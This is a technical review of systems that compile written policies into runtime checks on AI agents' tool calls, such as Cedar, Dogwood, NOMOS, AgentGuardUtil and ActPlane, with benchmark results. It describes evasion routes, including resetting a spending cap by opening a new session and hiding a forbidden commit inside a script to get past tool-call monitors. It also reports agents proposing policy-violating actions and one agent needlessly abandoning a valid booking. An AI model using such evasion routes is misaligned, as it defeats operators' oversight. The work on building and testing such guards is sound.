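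The policy also lets an agent retry a failed write if it can confirm that the first attempt had no effect, and it tells the agent to ask whether a duplicate entry is intended. The compiled rules forbid all retries and duplicates, omitting these exceptions, as noted in the comments. The limit of 50 results isn't in the policy, which only tells the agent to retrieve what it needs. For a patient with a long history, that could be more than 50 readings.

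Most of the refused writes, then, probably did lack a confirmation and were correctly refused, even where other rules misfired on the same call. The blocked lookups are more worrying because they didn't need a confirmation. The rules that could have stopped them include the invented limit of 50 and a ban on any further call after a tool error, even a harmless one. This is an inference from the rules and the totals, because Mondl and colleagues didn't label the refused calls as right or wrong.

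Reviewers could settle the matter by judging a sample of refused calls against the 88 written rules, without knowing which Cedar rule had fired. Counts of the calls that each rule alone refused, broken down by setup, would also help. In the third setup the agent apparently had a tool for requesting confirmation, yet Cedar blocked 85 of the 86 runs with a write. Either the agent didn't use the tool or the reply didn't set the flag. A live test with a simulated user who answers confirmation requests would show how many legitimate tasks the agent can still complete.

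The counts suggest that the rules missed some violations too. One rule requires the user to confirm, before any medication order, that someone has reviewed the patient's allergies. It fired only 3 times, although another rule flagged 63 medication orders for lacking a drug code. The Python code treats the review as confirmed if a user's message contains a word such as "checked", "verified" or "none", so it may have accepted messages that had nothing to do with allergies. The rule also doesn't apply to raw web requests, which could explain part of the gap.

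Unlike the refund example, this rule set starts with a `permit` for everything, which overrides Cedar's default-deny. All its other rules forbid calls, so if the compiler misses a clause, the calls that clause should have stopped go through.

### Adding order and totals with Dogwood

Cedar is stateless, so it gives the same answer to the same request whatever happened before. A Cedar rule can limit each transfer to $10,000, but it can't stop an agent from making ten such transfers in a row, because the tenth request doesn't include any record of the other nine. In the medical test, Python code had to summarise the history as flags before Cedar could use it. Cedar's analysis could check the rules that read these flags, but not the Python code that set them.

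Dogwood is AWS's extension of Cedar for rules that depend on what happened earlier in a session. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* reports that AWS released the language around the end of July 2026 and that AgentCore supports it. Every valid Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy. The engine records the session's tool calls and their results, and a rule can refer to that record in a block marked `temporal`.

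AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* uses a bank's customer-service agent as its example. The bank's policy bars a transfer unless the agent has verified the caller's identity for the same account in the previous 15 minutes. The generated rule, again with shortened names, is:

```
permit(
  principal,
  action == "initiate_transfer",
  resource
)
when temporal {
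  formerly within 15m "verify_identity"::response {
    input.account:   context.input.account,
    output.verified: true
  }
};
```

`formerly within 15m` looks for a matching event in the last 15 minutes. `::response` means the earlier call must have returned a result, and `output.verified: true` means the check must have succeeded. The remaining line requires the account in the earlier check to match the one in the proposed transfer. Suppose the agent verifies the caller for account A at 10:00. A transfer from A at 10:10 may go ahead. The gate refuses a transfer from account B at 10:12 because the accounts don't match, and another from A at 10:20 because the verification is more than 15 minutes old.

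Dogwood can also count events and add up amounts. The bank wants to block a transfer if it would bring the total transferred in the past 12 hours above $50,000. The model translated this into a rule that adds up `::request` events, which AWS explains as every transfer the agent attempted, successful or not. AWS calls this the safer reading, but it can cause false refusals. If the agent mistakenly requests a $60,000 transfer, the gate refuses it but still counts it toward the total. For the next 12 hours, the gate will then refuse even a $100 transfer in that session, though no money has moved. However, AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* describes a request event as one recorded for each "authorized" request, and a denied request as an error event. In that case, the failed attempt might not count.

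But counting only completed transfers can let an agent exceed the cap. In InfoQ's example, the cap is $5,000 and the agent sends three transfers of $2,000 at once. None has finished when the gate checks them, so a rule that adds up completed transfers gets a total of zero and allows all three, whereas one that adds up requests refuses the third.

AWS's example of a single-use approval seems to have the same weakness. It allows a transfer if no other transfer has finished since the latest approval, so two transfers sent together could both use one approval. LeanGuard avoids this by recording each approved call before the tool runs.

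The compiler for Dogwood first splits the document into single rules and sets aside those that Dogwood can't express. It translates the rest and runs the translations through Dogwood's own command-line tools, returning any error messages to the model for a limited number of rounds. The early filter is a sensible addition, because a model that has to translate every rule may turn an inexpressible one into a valid policy that enforces something else.

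AWS gives examples of rules that should be set aside. An instruction to act in the customer's best financial interest doesn't set a condition on any tool call. A rule to redact a Social Security number would require the gate to change a call, but the gate can only allow or refuse one. Dogwood also can't ban wire transfers on weekends and bank holidays, because it has no calendar of them.

AWS publishes no figures on how often the sorting or the translation is right. It returns each policy next to the sentence it came from and tells customers to compare the two, because validation can't confirm that a policy matches what its author intended.

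That comparison matters more for Dogwood than for Cedar. InfoQ reports that AWS made Dogwood a separate language because Cedar's automated analysis doesn't work on temporal conditions. Rules about history therefore lose the check that found the impossible "Gold and Platinum" condition, and in these rules one word, such as `request` or `response`, can change which calls go through.

The history covers only one session, and the caller supplies the session's ID. AWS's *Temporal policies* warns that a new session starts a new count. This is safe for the identity rule, because the gate refuses the transfer when the history contains no verification. But a caller can get past a spending cap by starting a new session, because an empty history restores the full allowance. Conditions also can't look back further than 24 hours, so a monthly limit has to be enforced elsewhere.

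With Dogwood, the airline could enforce much of its cancellation rule. If the agent has looked up a reservation earlier in the session, a rule could match the ID and read the cabin from the recorded result. But the history contains only tool calls, so a rule could not check for a customer's "yes" in the chat. The airline would need a separate tool that asks the customer and returns the answer, much like the bank agent's tool for requesting a supervisor's approval. As in NOMOS, the answer would have to come from the customer, not the agent.

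## NOMOS: what goes wrong when extracted rules are enforced as written

Unlike AWS, Yu and colleagues report how often the model in NOMOS extracts a faulty rule, and they sort the mistakes by type. More than a third of the rules the model proposed for the airline had a structural fault. Software found these faults by comparing lists of names, without a prover or a second model. Corners Co., where the team works, has kept the compiler private but published every rule that the gate enforced.

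### From clause to rule in four passes

Before anything is compiled, a person prepares the fixed stock of predicates. For each predicate they write the code that evaluates it and fill in two tables. The Enable table lists the tools that can clear the predicate, meaning that running one of them lifts the block. The Reads table lists the arguments that the predicate's code looks at. The compiler then makes four passes:

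1. Ordinary software splits the policy into clauses and notes which section each came from.
2. A model proposes candidate rules for each clause. It may only complete the phrase "block when ..." with a condition from the fixed stock and name the tools to guard.
3. Software checks each candidate against the list of tools and the two tables, then repairs or rejects it if something doesn't fit.
4. Software writes out the surviving rules, each with its source clause, and logs every repair and rejection.

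The model processes the policy five times because its output varies even at temperature 0, the setting meant to minimise randomness. A rule is kept for a given tool only if it appears in at least three of the five outputs.

The phrase is fixed because the model sometimes reversed rules when it could write them freely, so that they blocked the permitted case. Software now determines from the chosen condition whether the rule is a prohibition or a precondition. Yu and colleagues report no reversed rules after this change.

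For the clause "Basic economy flights cannot be modified," the model proposes a rule that prohibits calls to `update_reservation_flights` when the predicate `cabin_is_basic_economy` is true. The predicate is in the stock, the tool exists, and the tool accepts the reservation ID that the predicate reads, so the rule passes every check. But the rule is too broad, because the same tool also changes the cabin class, which the policy allows for basic economy customers. The checks compare names, so they can't detect a difference in meaning.

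### The authentication deadlock

The retail policy that Barres and colleagues print tells the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation, by finding their user ID through an email address or through a name and zip code. The model turned this into a rule that any reader of the policy might write down:

```
block when:  the user has not been authenticated
tools:       all of them
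```

Suppose a customer gives an email address, and the agent proposes `find_user_id_by_email`. The gate blocks the call because the customer hasn't been authenticated yet. The agent then asks for a name and zip code and proposes `find_user_id_by_name_zip`, which the gate blocks for the same reason. No other tool can authenticate the customer, so the gate will block every later call too.

A human employee would understand that looking up the customer is how you authenticate them. The compiler gets the same result with a subtraction:

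```
tools = tools - Enable[user_not_authenticated]
```

The Enable table lists the two lookup tools for this predicate, so the compiler removes them from the rule. The finished rule guards ten other retail tools and still enforces the clause. This repair works only if the table is complete. If its author had listed only the email lookup, the rule would still block the zip-code lookup, and a customer who had forgotten their email address could get no help.

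### The other structural defects

Four of the 53 retail candidates contained this deadlock. These are the outcomes for all the candidates:

| | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates from five samples | 79 | 53 |
| Repaired: rule blocks the tools that would clear it | 0 | 4 |
| Repaired: confirmation required for read-only tools | 5 | 0 |
| Predicate reads an argument the tool doesn't have | 8 rejected | 1 repaired |
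| Rejected: no tool in the domain can clear the rule | 5 | 0 |
| Rejected: rule covers all tools and can't be narrowed | 11 | 2 |
| Rejected: too few votes | 3 | 1 |
| Merged as duplicates | 42 | 45 |
| Enforced | 10 | 5 |

Repaired candidates go on to the vote, so they appear again below. Of the 69 candidates lost between the initial 79 and the final 10 rules, 42 were duplicates that were merged, because the five samples produce most rules several times. The structural faults affected 29 airline candidates (37%) and 7 retail candidates (13%).

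The model wrongly required a "yes" from the customer for eight tools that only look things up or do calculations. This would have been a nuisance, but the compiler keeps the confirmation requirement only for tools that change data.

The argument fault is more serious. Five candidate rules for the airline domain tied a clause about insurance to the tool for changing flights, which lacks the argument that the predicate reads. Yu and colleagues say that such a rule would block the tool permanently. In their version of NOMOS for AgentDojo, the same fault instead means that the rule never fires and nobody notices, because a prohibition counts as false if its argument is missing. With rules of this kind on the Slack tasks, 15 of 105 attacks succeeded through a call that the gate allowed. After the compiler switched the affected tools to a broader predicate that could read their arguments, no attacks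 succeeded this way, but the agent also completed far fewer legitimate tasks.

Another five airline candidates required authentication, but the airline has no tool that authenticates anyone, so the agent could never have satisfied them.

The compiler also looks for pairs of rules that contradict each other. If one rule lets a tool run only on pending orders and another lets it run only on delivered orders, no order can satisfy both. When NOMOS loads a file containing such a pair, it removes the tool from both rules. The tool can then run again, but without any check on the order's status.

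Rejection has a similar drawback. One of the rejected rules, which covered too many tools, concerned who is eligible for compensation. None of the ten enforced airline rules deals with that, so the gate lets the agent send a certificate to anyone who confirms that they want one.

None of the candidates named a tool that didn't exist. A larger, frontier model made fewer mistakes, but six of its 91 airline candidates still read an argument that the tool lacked. One of its 15 finished rules required authentication before any of the airline's 14 tools could run, which would have stopped the agent from doing anything. The gate repeats most of the checks whenever it loads a rule file, and it dropped this rule.

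### What would run without the checks

To see what each check contributes, Yu and colleagues extracted a new set of candidate rules, 69 for the airline and 46 for retail, and ran them all through the compiler several times with different checks switched off. They counted a rule as unable to function if it blocked the only tools that could clear it, if no tool could clear it, or if it read an argument the tool didn't have.

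| Checks | Airline rules | Cannot function | Retail rules | Cannot function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 8 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| All but the deadlock check | 8 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| All but the argument check | 10 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| All but the check that some tool can clear the rule | 9 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| None | 14 | 8 | 5 | 3 |

The zeros in the top row are close to true by definition, because the three ways a rule can be unable to function match three of the checks. The bottom row is more informative. It shows that if a developer connected this model's output directly to a gate, more than half of the rules would be broken and the retail agent could not help any customer.

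The middle rows show that voting can't replace the checks. Voting removes a model's occasional mistakes, but not the ones it makes every time. It was still enabled when the authentication deadlock got through, so most of the samples must have contained the deadlock.

Voting doesn't make the result fully repeatable either. This extraction used the same policies and the same model as the main one, but gave 8 airline rules instead of 10 and 4 retail rules instead of 5. Recompiling an unchanged policy could therefore change which clauses the gate enforces, so a company should compare the old and new rule files before switching.

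Yu and colleagues didn't run an agent with the unchecked rules. A developer would notice the retail deadlock in the first trial conversation, and tests like ToolGuard's would probably expose it too. The checks are more valuable for tools the agent rarely uses, where a broken rule might go unnoticed for months.

### Why two rules can still block each other

The deadlock check looks at one rule at a time. Suppose the shop adds a clause telling the agent to look up the order before searching for the customer, and the compiler produces these two rules:

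```
rule A: block find_user_id_by_email and find_user_id_by_name_zip
        until the agent has called get_order_details

rule B: block get_order_details
        until the user has been authenticated
```

Rule A blocks the two customer lookups until `get_order_details` clears it, and rule B blocks `get_order_details` until a customer lookup clears it. Both rules pass because neither guards the tools that can clear it, but together they stop the agent from looking up either the customer or the order.

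This example is invented, but Yu and colleagues built a pair of rules with the same problem from their own predicates, and the gate loaded it without an error. They claim that their checks remove the faults they list, but not that a whole rule file is free of deadlocks.

The Enable table already contains most of the information a stronger check would need. A compiler could first mark as reachable every tool that no rule makes dependent on another tool. It could then mark a guarded tool as reachable once reachable tools can clear all the rules that guard it, and repeat this step until nothing changes. Any tools still unmarked would be stuck. In the example, all three tools would remain unmarked, and a person could decide which clause to rewrite.

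### Replaying old runs before deployment

A rule can pass every structural check and still forbid the wrong thing. NOMOS therefore also replays the compiled rules over recorded runs in which an agent with no gate solved its task. For each pair of a rule and a tool, it calculates the share of the agent's calls that the rule would have blocked, and flags the pair if that share is 90% or more.

A mistake in telecom led to the test. The policy tells the agent to check that a bill is overdue before sending the customer a payment request, because the tool doesn't check this itself. The compiler produced a rule that blocked payment requests when the customer had an overdue bill, which is the only time the agent should send one. The "block when" phrase is meant to prevent this kind of reversal. The stock of predicates included one for an overdue bill, and the model presumably picked it because it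 matched the wording of the clause.

The same rule also guarded `resume_line`, which restores a suspended phone line. There it was right, since the policy allows the agent to lift the suspension only after the customer has paid all overdue bills. The replay separated the two cases clearly:

| Tool guarded by the rule | Calls refused in successful runs |
|---|---|
| `send_payment_request` | 47 of 49 |
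| `resume_line` | 0 of 44 |

Deleting the whole rule would have removed its useful half, so NOMOS reports the faulty pairing and leaves the other unchanged. The mistake would have mattered because 49 of the 96 successful telecom runs included a payment request.

This is the only faulty rule the replay has caught, and it is why Yu and colleagues set the threshold at 90% instead of 100%. On the airline tasks, the confirmation rule would have refused 5 of the 6 bookings in successful runs, or 83%. If it had refused the sixth too, the replay would have flagged a rule that the policy plainly requires. Yu and colleagues explain that the agent often made a second change on a single "yes", and that it could have asked again if the gate had been live. Their explanation is reasonable, but it means a careless agent can cause a high refusal rate as easily as a bad rule can.

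The threshold also misses smaller errors. The basic economy rule wrongly refuses some cabin changes, but far too few for the threshold to flag it. Decision Gate may instead discard good checks, because it drops any question that flags more than a tenth of logged calls. Both methods need recorded runs, which a company deploying its first agent doesn't have, and NOMOS also needs a record of which runs succeeded.

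### Fewer violations, and fewer changes to bookings

Yu and colleagues then ran the compiled rules live on all 50 airline tasks, five times each, and on 114 retail tasks, four times each. The agent was gemma-4-26B, the open-weight model that had also compiled the rules. To count violations, they replayed separate hand-written rules, 16 for the airline and 11 for retail, over the calls that reached the tools. A comparison with a model judge later led them to add two of the retail rules. The last column here is calculated from their counts:

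| | State-changing calls | Violations | Calls without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, no gate | 353 | 234 (66.3%) | 119 |
| Airline, NOMOS | 116 | 3 (2.6%) | 113 |
| Retail, no gate | 611 | 188 (30.8%) | 423 |
| Retail, NOMOS | 582 | 40 (6.9%) | 542 |

The 95% confidence intervals for the gated rates are 0.9% to 7.3% for airline and 5.1% to 9.2% for retail, so the drop is too large to be chance. Most of the remaining violations involve clauses for which the compiler produced no rule or left out a tool.

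With the gate, the number of airline changes fell by two thirds. By the count above, the drop was mostly in violations, since the agent made 119 compliant changes without the gate and 113 with it. But this depends on what the customer's "yes" covers. If one "yes" may cover several announced actions, only about 130 of the 353 ungated calls were violations, and the gate reduced the number of compliant changes by about half, from about 223 to 113. In retail, the number of compliant changes rose on either reading.

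The gate refused 226 calls in the airline runs and 208 in the retail runs. Confirmation accounted for most of these refusals, 61% in airline and 84% in retail. Cancellation eligibility accounted for another 23% in airline.

### Task success

| | No gate | NOMOS | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline pass^1 | 39.2% | 47.6% | +8.4 (−1.2 to +18.0) |
| Airline pass^2 | 27.4% | 40.6% | +13.2 (+2.6 to +24.0) |
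| Airline pass^3 | 23.0% | 37.0% | +14.0 (+2.6 to +25.4) |
| Airline pass^4 | 21.2% | 34.4% | +13.2 (+0.8 to +25.6) |
| Airline pass^5 | 20.0% | 32.0% | +12.0 (−2.0 to +26.0) |
| Retail pass^1 | 52.4% | 50.2% | −2.2 (−7.9 to +3.5) |
| Retail pass^4 | 24.6% | 22.8% | −1.8 (−9.6 to +6.1) |

The airline gain is statistically significant for two, three and four attempts, though the tests are not corrected for multiple comparisons. Retail shows no significant change. Yu and colleagues attribute the difference to how τ²-bench scores a run. A forbidden cancellation leaves the airline's database in the wrong state, so the run fails, and blocking the cancellation can save it. Processing a retail return without the confirmation does not leave the database in the wrong state.

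Part of the airline gain may come from tasks where the agent succeeds by changing nothing. Kang and colleagues judge that the agent should refuse 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so an agent that never changed anything could succeed on up to 48% of them. The gated agent scored 47.6%. It did make 113 compliant changes, but Yu and colleagues don't report success separately for the tasks that call for a change.

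This doubt is stronger for the other agent, Llama-3.3-70B. With the same ten rules, its pass^1 rose from 22.8% to 46.8% (interval for the gain, 13.2 to 35.6 points), and its violation rate fell from 86.9% to 7.1%. But it made only 28 changes in 250 runs, so it changed nothing in at least 89 of its 117 successful runs. That is still better than cancelling ineligible bookings, but it doesn't show that customers with valid requests got what they wanted.

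In one recorded conversation, a customer confirmed a valid booking request, but the tool call failed because of a formatting error. The agent retried without asking the customer to confirm again, and the gate refused because the first attempt had used up the confirmation. The agent only needed another "yes", but it apologised for a "system restriction" and transferred the customer to a human.

Yu and colleagues also measured the share of runs that succeeded without breaking any checked clause, which is close to the safe success rate that Dantas and colleagues recommend. This share rose from 32.4% to 47.6% for the airline and from 41.0% to 47.8% for retail. If one "yes" may cover several actions, the airline gain remains significant, but the retail gain shrinks to 0.7 points, with an interval from −4.6 to +5.9.

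### Compiled rules against hand-written ones

With the 16 hand-written airline rules in the gate, the agent's pass^1 was 42.8% and its pass^5 was 28.0%, compared with 47.6% and 32.0% with the ten compiled rules. The compiled rules' 4.8-point lead in pass^1 is just significant (interval 0.4 to 9.6), but their lead in pass^5 is not. The frontier model's 14 rules came out in between, at 46.4% and 30.0%.

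Yu and colleagues sensibly don't claim that the compiled rules are better, since a test with 50 tasks could miss a real difference of several points in either direction. The longer list may also have scored lower because it enforces more of the policy, including procedural steps that earn no credit on the benchmark.

NOMOS describes the compilation as free because it took 40 calls to a self-hosted model, while compiling with a frontier model cost $1.02. This leaves out the most skilled part of the work, since a person had already written the code for every predicate, including the one that decides whether a reservation is eligible for cancellation. At least one predicate, the basic economy test, appears in both the compiled and the hand-written rules. The experiment therefore shows that a small model can match clauses to ready-made predicates and tools about as well as a person can, but not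 that a model can replace the person who writes the predicates.

### Four gates written by hand

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, wrote four checks in Python for the τ²-bench airline domain without using a compiler. Each check reads the database and the proposed call, and either allows the call or refuses it with a reason. If a check crashes, the call goes through.

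NOMOS studies failures that nobody notices at the time. In 78% of gpt-4o-mini's failures on airline tasks, the database ended up wrong although no tool had reported an error. With gates that could refuse tool calls, the model's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, a gain of 12.4 points (interval 4.0 to 21.2). Repeating the experiment with 15 new runs per task gave almost the same gain, 12.3 points. The share of tasks the model solved on all five attempts rose from 8.0% to 26.0%. Most of the improvement came from the 26 tasks in which a gate refused at least one call.

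They also checked the refusals against the benchmark's reference solutions, and counted a refusal as correct if the reference solution avoids the call too:

| Gate | Calls refused | Correct refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Reservation is eligible for cancellation | 161 | 161 (100%) |
| Agent has read the record before changing it | 90 | 70 (78%) |
| Baggage change fits the allowance | 42 | 2 (5%) |
| Passenger count stays the same | 9 | 9 (100%) |

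The hand-written baggage gate was wrong 40 times out of 42, so writing a rule by hand doesn't guarantee that it works. Reddy and colleagues conclude that the cancellation gate produces almost all of the gain. The gate's perfect record supports this, but their removal test supports it only weakly. Removing the cancellation gate from a set of five lowered success by just 2 points, while removing any one of the others raised it by 3 to 6.

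The cancellation gate made a clear difference in a task where the customer lies to get an ineligible cancellation. Agents with the gate solved the task in all 16 attempts, while agents without it solved it at most once in 16. The gate reads the booking time from the database, so the customer's lie doesn't affect its decision. In another task, the gate repeatedly blocked the agent, but the agent still failed all five attempts.

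The four gates and the ten NOMOS rules improved airline success by similar amounts, and their intervals overlap widely. None of the four gates checks whether the customer has said yes, and most of NOMOS's refusals occurred because the customer had not. A few checks on database records may be enough if the aim is only to pass more airline tasks. A company that wants its agent to ask before acting also needs the confirmation rule, even if its benchmark score stays the same.

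The retail results are also consistent with this. Retail tools already refuse many forbidden calls, such as cancelling an order that has shipped, so a gate has fewer hidden errors to prevent. On eight retail tasks, successful runs fell from 40 of 64 to 37 of 64 with hand-written gates, a difference within the noise. Reddy and colleagues attribute most of the loss to a bug that blocked corrected retries.

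Reddy and colleagues also tried the airline gates with gpt-5.2, a much stronger agent than either of those in the NOMOS experiments. Its success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but they ran this only once, and the interval for the gain almost reaches zero (0.4 to 20.8 points). The gates refused at least one call in 43 of the 250 runs, so the agent was still proposing changes that the policy forbids. But in three tasks it did worse after a gate refused a call. They had chosen the gates using the weaker model, and they recommend auditing the refusals again whenever the agent's model changes.

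## A car assistant and coding agents: rules that demand actions and rules in the operating system

A gate that can only allow or refuse tool calls is little help when the policy requires an action. For example, a car's policy may require closing the windows when the air conditioning is turned on. If the gate refuses a driver's request for air conditioning, the windows stay open and the car isn't cooled. Coding agents pose another problem because they can run almost any command and can therefore break a rule without proposing a tool call that looks like a violation.

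### The air-conditioning rule

*CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026) simulates an in-car assistant with 58 tools and 19 policies. One policy requires an agent that turns on the air conditioning to also close all windows "if they are open more than 20%" and set the fan to level 1 if it is at 0. These are obligations, actions that a policy requires because of another action.

*Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) notes that neither Cedar nor Rego, another policy language, has a construct for obligations. In its example, an agent may install software only if it accepts a duty to notify the company's chief information security officer.

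A gate could treat the window clause as a precondition and block the air conditioning while any window is open more than 20%. The agent would then have to work out which windows to close. The gate would also block an agent that proposed closing the windows and turning on the air conditioning together, because the windows would still be open when the gate checked.

AgentGuardUtil compiles the clause into the missing calls instead. Bouchekir, Safin and Momcilovic (2026), in *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations*, describe two passes, both by a language model, at the start of the first conversation under a given policy. The first pass gives each rule a type and a trigger. In simplified notation, the window rule becomes:

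```
rule 011
  type:         automatic action
  trigger:      set_air_conditioning
  requirement:  close windows open more than 20%
```

Other types include prohibitions, confirmations and disclosures. The compiler splits compound clauses, so the fan setting should become a separate rule. The second pass turns the requirement into something a program can carry out:

```
read:       get_vehicle_window_positions
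check:      window_*_position > 20
then call:  open_close_window(<matching window>, 0)
```

The asterisk matches any window, and the matching window's name goes into the call. This resolves an ambiguity in the English wording, which could also mean that every window must close if any one is open too far.

Suppose the driver's window is open 25%, the front passenger's 100%, and the two rear windows 0% and 10%. The agent drafts a single call, to turn on the air conditioning. The check then works as follows:

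1. The draft contains the trigger, so rule 011 applies. If the agent hasn't read the window positions yet, it must do that first.
2. The software works out what the positions would be after the draft had run. This draft doesn't move any windows, so they stay the same.
3. Two windows exceed 20%. The software returns the two calls that would close them, with the readings as evidence.
4. The agent adds the calls. In the new projection both windows are at 0%, so the draft passes.

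The projection also catches violations that the draft itself would cause, such as opening all the windows to 50% while turning on the air conditioning. The software flags unnecessary actions too, such as closing the rear window that is open only 10%. CAR-bench penalises an unwanted change even if the agent later reverses it, because unexpected movements can distract a driver.

If the compiler can't validate a call's arguments, it drops the executable part, and the rule becomes advisory. This prevents calls that the car can't perform, but not valid calls that the policy doesn't require. If the model wrote 2 instead of 20, the software would require the agent to close the window that's open 10%. A mistaken obligation like this can make the car do something nobody asked for, whereas a mistaken prohibition stops the agent from acting.

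Bouchekir and colleagues say the checks guarantee compliance, but their algorithm can release a draft that still fails. After a limited number of revisions, the algorithm gives the agent a final list of definite faults, and the agent revises once more. The algorithm then releases the answer without checking it again. A check that crashes reports no fault. The software also stops requiring an action once the agent has removed that action from its draft, so an agent that keeps leaving the windows open could still turn on the air conditioning.

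### What the car benchmark measured

The organisers of a CAR-bench competition ran AgentGuardUtil on 30 hidden tasks, three times each, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the agent. These counts are converted from the published percentages:

| | Organisers' baseline | AgentGuardUtil |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 54 of 90 | 60 of 90 |
| Tasks solved at least once | 20 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Tasks solved all three times | 15 of 30 | 16 of 30 |

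The competition ranked entries by the last row, where the gain is a single task. AgentGuardUtil used 362,000 tokens per attempt, compared with 82,000 for the baseline. It took 19.2 seconds per turn instead of 3.2, a delay that a driver would notice.

Bouchekir and colleagues report neither a separate score for policy compliance nor a count of compilation errors. A successful attempt must comply with the policy and meet other conditions, such as ending the conversation properly. The system also has 25 other deterministic checks and a model that reviews uncertain findings, and it was not tested without the compiled obligations. The results therefore don't show how much compilation improved compliance, or how often it produced a wrong rule. CAR-bench's *At a Glance* allows any model and any architecture in this track, so the ranking compares whole systems.

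The system did best on tasks where a tool or some information was missing and the agent had to admit it, solving 7 of 10 all three times. Bouchekir and colleagues attribute this to checks on identifiers and arguments rather than to obligations. On the ordinary tasks, where the agent has to leave the car in the right state, the system solved 5 of 10. The researchers suggest turning more of the policy into executable rules, because the checks can't detect a problem that no rule covers.

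Another entrant, Matveev (2026), wrote the policies into the tools by hand. The tools in *Policy as Code* apply rules such as the ban on high beams with fog lights whenever the agent calls them. With GPT-5.5 as the agent, this system also succeeded in 60 of 90 attempts, but it solved 18 tasks all three times. The agents' models differed, so the two extra tasks don't show that hand-written rules are better. With only 19 policies, writing them by hand is practical, and Kirmayr and colleagues suggest that the car's software could take over some automatic adjustments. This would suit the window rule, which needs no judgement once its meaning is settled.

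Matveev also handles required disclosures, such as telling the driver that a route has tolls. If the agent's reply omits one, the software adds it before the reply goes out. A tool-call gate can't enforce these disclosures.

### Why coding rules need the operating system

Many software projects have a rule that coding agents must run the tests before committing a change. A gate can block a direct call to `git commit`, but an agent can put the same command in a script called `release.sh` and run the script. The gate then receives only the request to run `release.sh`.

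*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) enforces its rules in the operating system, with checks at the points where programs start other programs, use files or open network connections. The checks cover every process the agent starts, so they can detect the commit inside the script. An operator can load rules before the agent starts, and the agent can add its own restrictions but can't weaken the operator's.

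The policies came from 64 popular GitHub repositories with `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md` files, which hold a project's instructions to coding agents. A model-assisted process extracted 2,116 statements and classified 1,361 of them as policies. People reviewed the labels on a sample of 100 statements. The policies differ in what a check would have to examine:

| What the check needs | Share of policies | Example |
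|---|---|---|
| The agent's reasoning or writing | 17% | Explain changes before making them |
| The contents of a file | 38% | Use `const` rather than `let` |
| One system event | 29% | Never push directly to the main branch |
| Several events, in order or linked by data | 16% | Run the tests before committing |

The last two groups make up the 607 policies that ActPlane can enforce. In simplified notation, the compiled rule for one project is:

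```
rule tests-before-commit
  kill    git commit
  unless  go test has succeeded
          since the last change to a .go file
  reason  "Run go test before committing."
```

The `since` condition is needed because a test run from before the latest edit didn't test the new code. `kill` ends the offending process. A rule can instead `block` an operation before it happens, or `notify` the agent and let it continue.

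Of the policies that concern files or system events, 74% depend on facts about the project or the current task. An airline's policy can be compiled once for all customers, but "run the tests" needs a different rule in each project. The model has to find out, for example, that a project runs its tests with `go test`.

### A rule that compiles can still be wrong

GPT-5.5 wrote the rules after reading each policy, its repository and a description of the rule language. All 607 policies compiled, two of them only after a second attempt. Writing the rules reportedly cost $0.028 per policy, or about $17 in total, excluding the cost of having people check them. A software engineer's time was estimated at $11 per rule.

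If the model had written `npm test` for a project that uses `go test`, the rule would still have compiled, but it would have killed every commit because the required command would never run.

To check the rules' meaning, Zheng and colleagues had two model agents review all of them and people review 100 chosen at random. They don't report how often the reviewers disagreed or how many rules they found wrong, so there is no accuracy figure to compare with the 100% compilation rate. Also, 66% of the rules' enforcement clauses only notify the agent, without stopping anything.

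A separate experiment gives a better idea of accuracy. For 38 of the 607 policies, Zheng and colleagues had a model generate two compliant runs and three violations each. In one violation the agent broke the rule directly, in another through a script, and in the third through a file that looked harmless. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the rules for this test, so the results aren't an error rate for GPT-5.5's 607 translations. With Qwen3.6-27B as the agent, the results were:

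| System | Wrong interventions in 76 compliant runs | Failures on 114 violations |
|---|---|---|
| Model judging each tool call | 28 | 70 |
| Text patterns matched to tool calls | 28 | 76 |
| FIDES, which tracks data between tool calls | 24 | 73 |
| ActPlane with generic refusals | 1 | 87 |
| ActPlane with explanations | 18 | 28 |

Enforcement in the operating system clearly helped with indirect violations. The three systems that monitor tool calls caught almost none of the violations hidden in harmless-looking files. ActPlane still failed on about a quarter of the violations and intervened wrongly in about a quarter of the compliant runs. Zheng and colleagues attribute 17 of the 18 wrong interventions to rules that were too broad. The scoring counts warnings as interventions, so not all 18 were wrongful blocks.

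ActPlane detected 88 of the violations and missed the other 26. The agent responded properly in 86 of the 88 detected cases. A violation also counts as handled if the agent receives a warning and tries to comply, even if the operation has already happened.

The version with generic refusals detected nearly as many violations, but the agent seldom corrected them because it didn't know what it had done wrong. That version intervened wrongly only once, probably because many of the rules only notify the agent, and it doesn't notice them without an explanation. The low count therefore doesn't mean that the version's rules were more accurate.

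Zheng and colleagues then showed the rule-writing model the evidence from the 28 failures and let it revise the rules once. The revised rules handled 26 of the 28, but the researchers reran only those failures. Broadening a rule is an easy way to fix one that is too narrow, but most of the wrong interventions came from rules that were too broad. The researchers therefore also needed to rerun the 76 compliant runs to check for new wrong interventions.

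ActPlane was also tested on 361 workplace tasks that invite unsafe behaviour, with rules that a model wrote from each task's description. Without ActPlane, the agent behaved unsafely in 106 tasks. ActPlane stopped the unsafe behaviour in 78 of these, but it also intervened in 16% of the tasks that the agent had completed safely without it.

ActPlane can miss some actions, such as a commit made by a custom Git program when the rule watches for `git`. It also doesn't inspect file contents, so the largest group of policies in the repositories needs other tools, such as the style checkers programmers already use.

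### Testing a rule before it controls a lock

Edge Skillguard tests each compiled rule before installing it, because an overly broad rule on a door lock could shut residents out of their home. Its rules for locks, garage doors, sirens and cameras use seven simple comparisons. To unlock the front door, for example, an agent needs a current permission from the home's main agent, and a phone, a camera or the door button must have indicated within the past 30 seconds that the resident is present.

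Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Policy, not Auto-Skill*, put each compiled policy through three checks:

1. The policy must have valid fields, comparisons and values.
2. It must keep four mandatory conditions on the permission and add at least one about the home.
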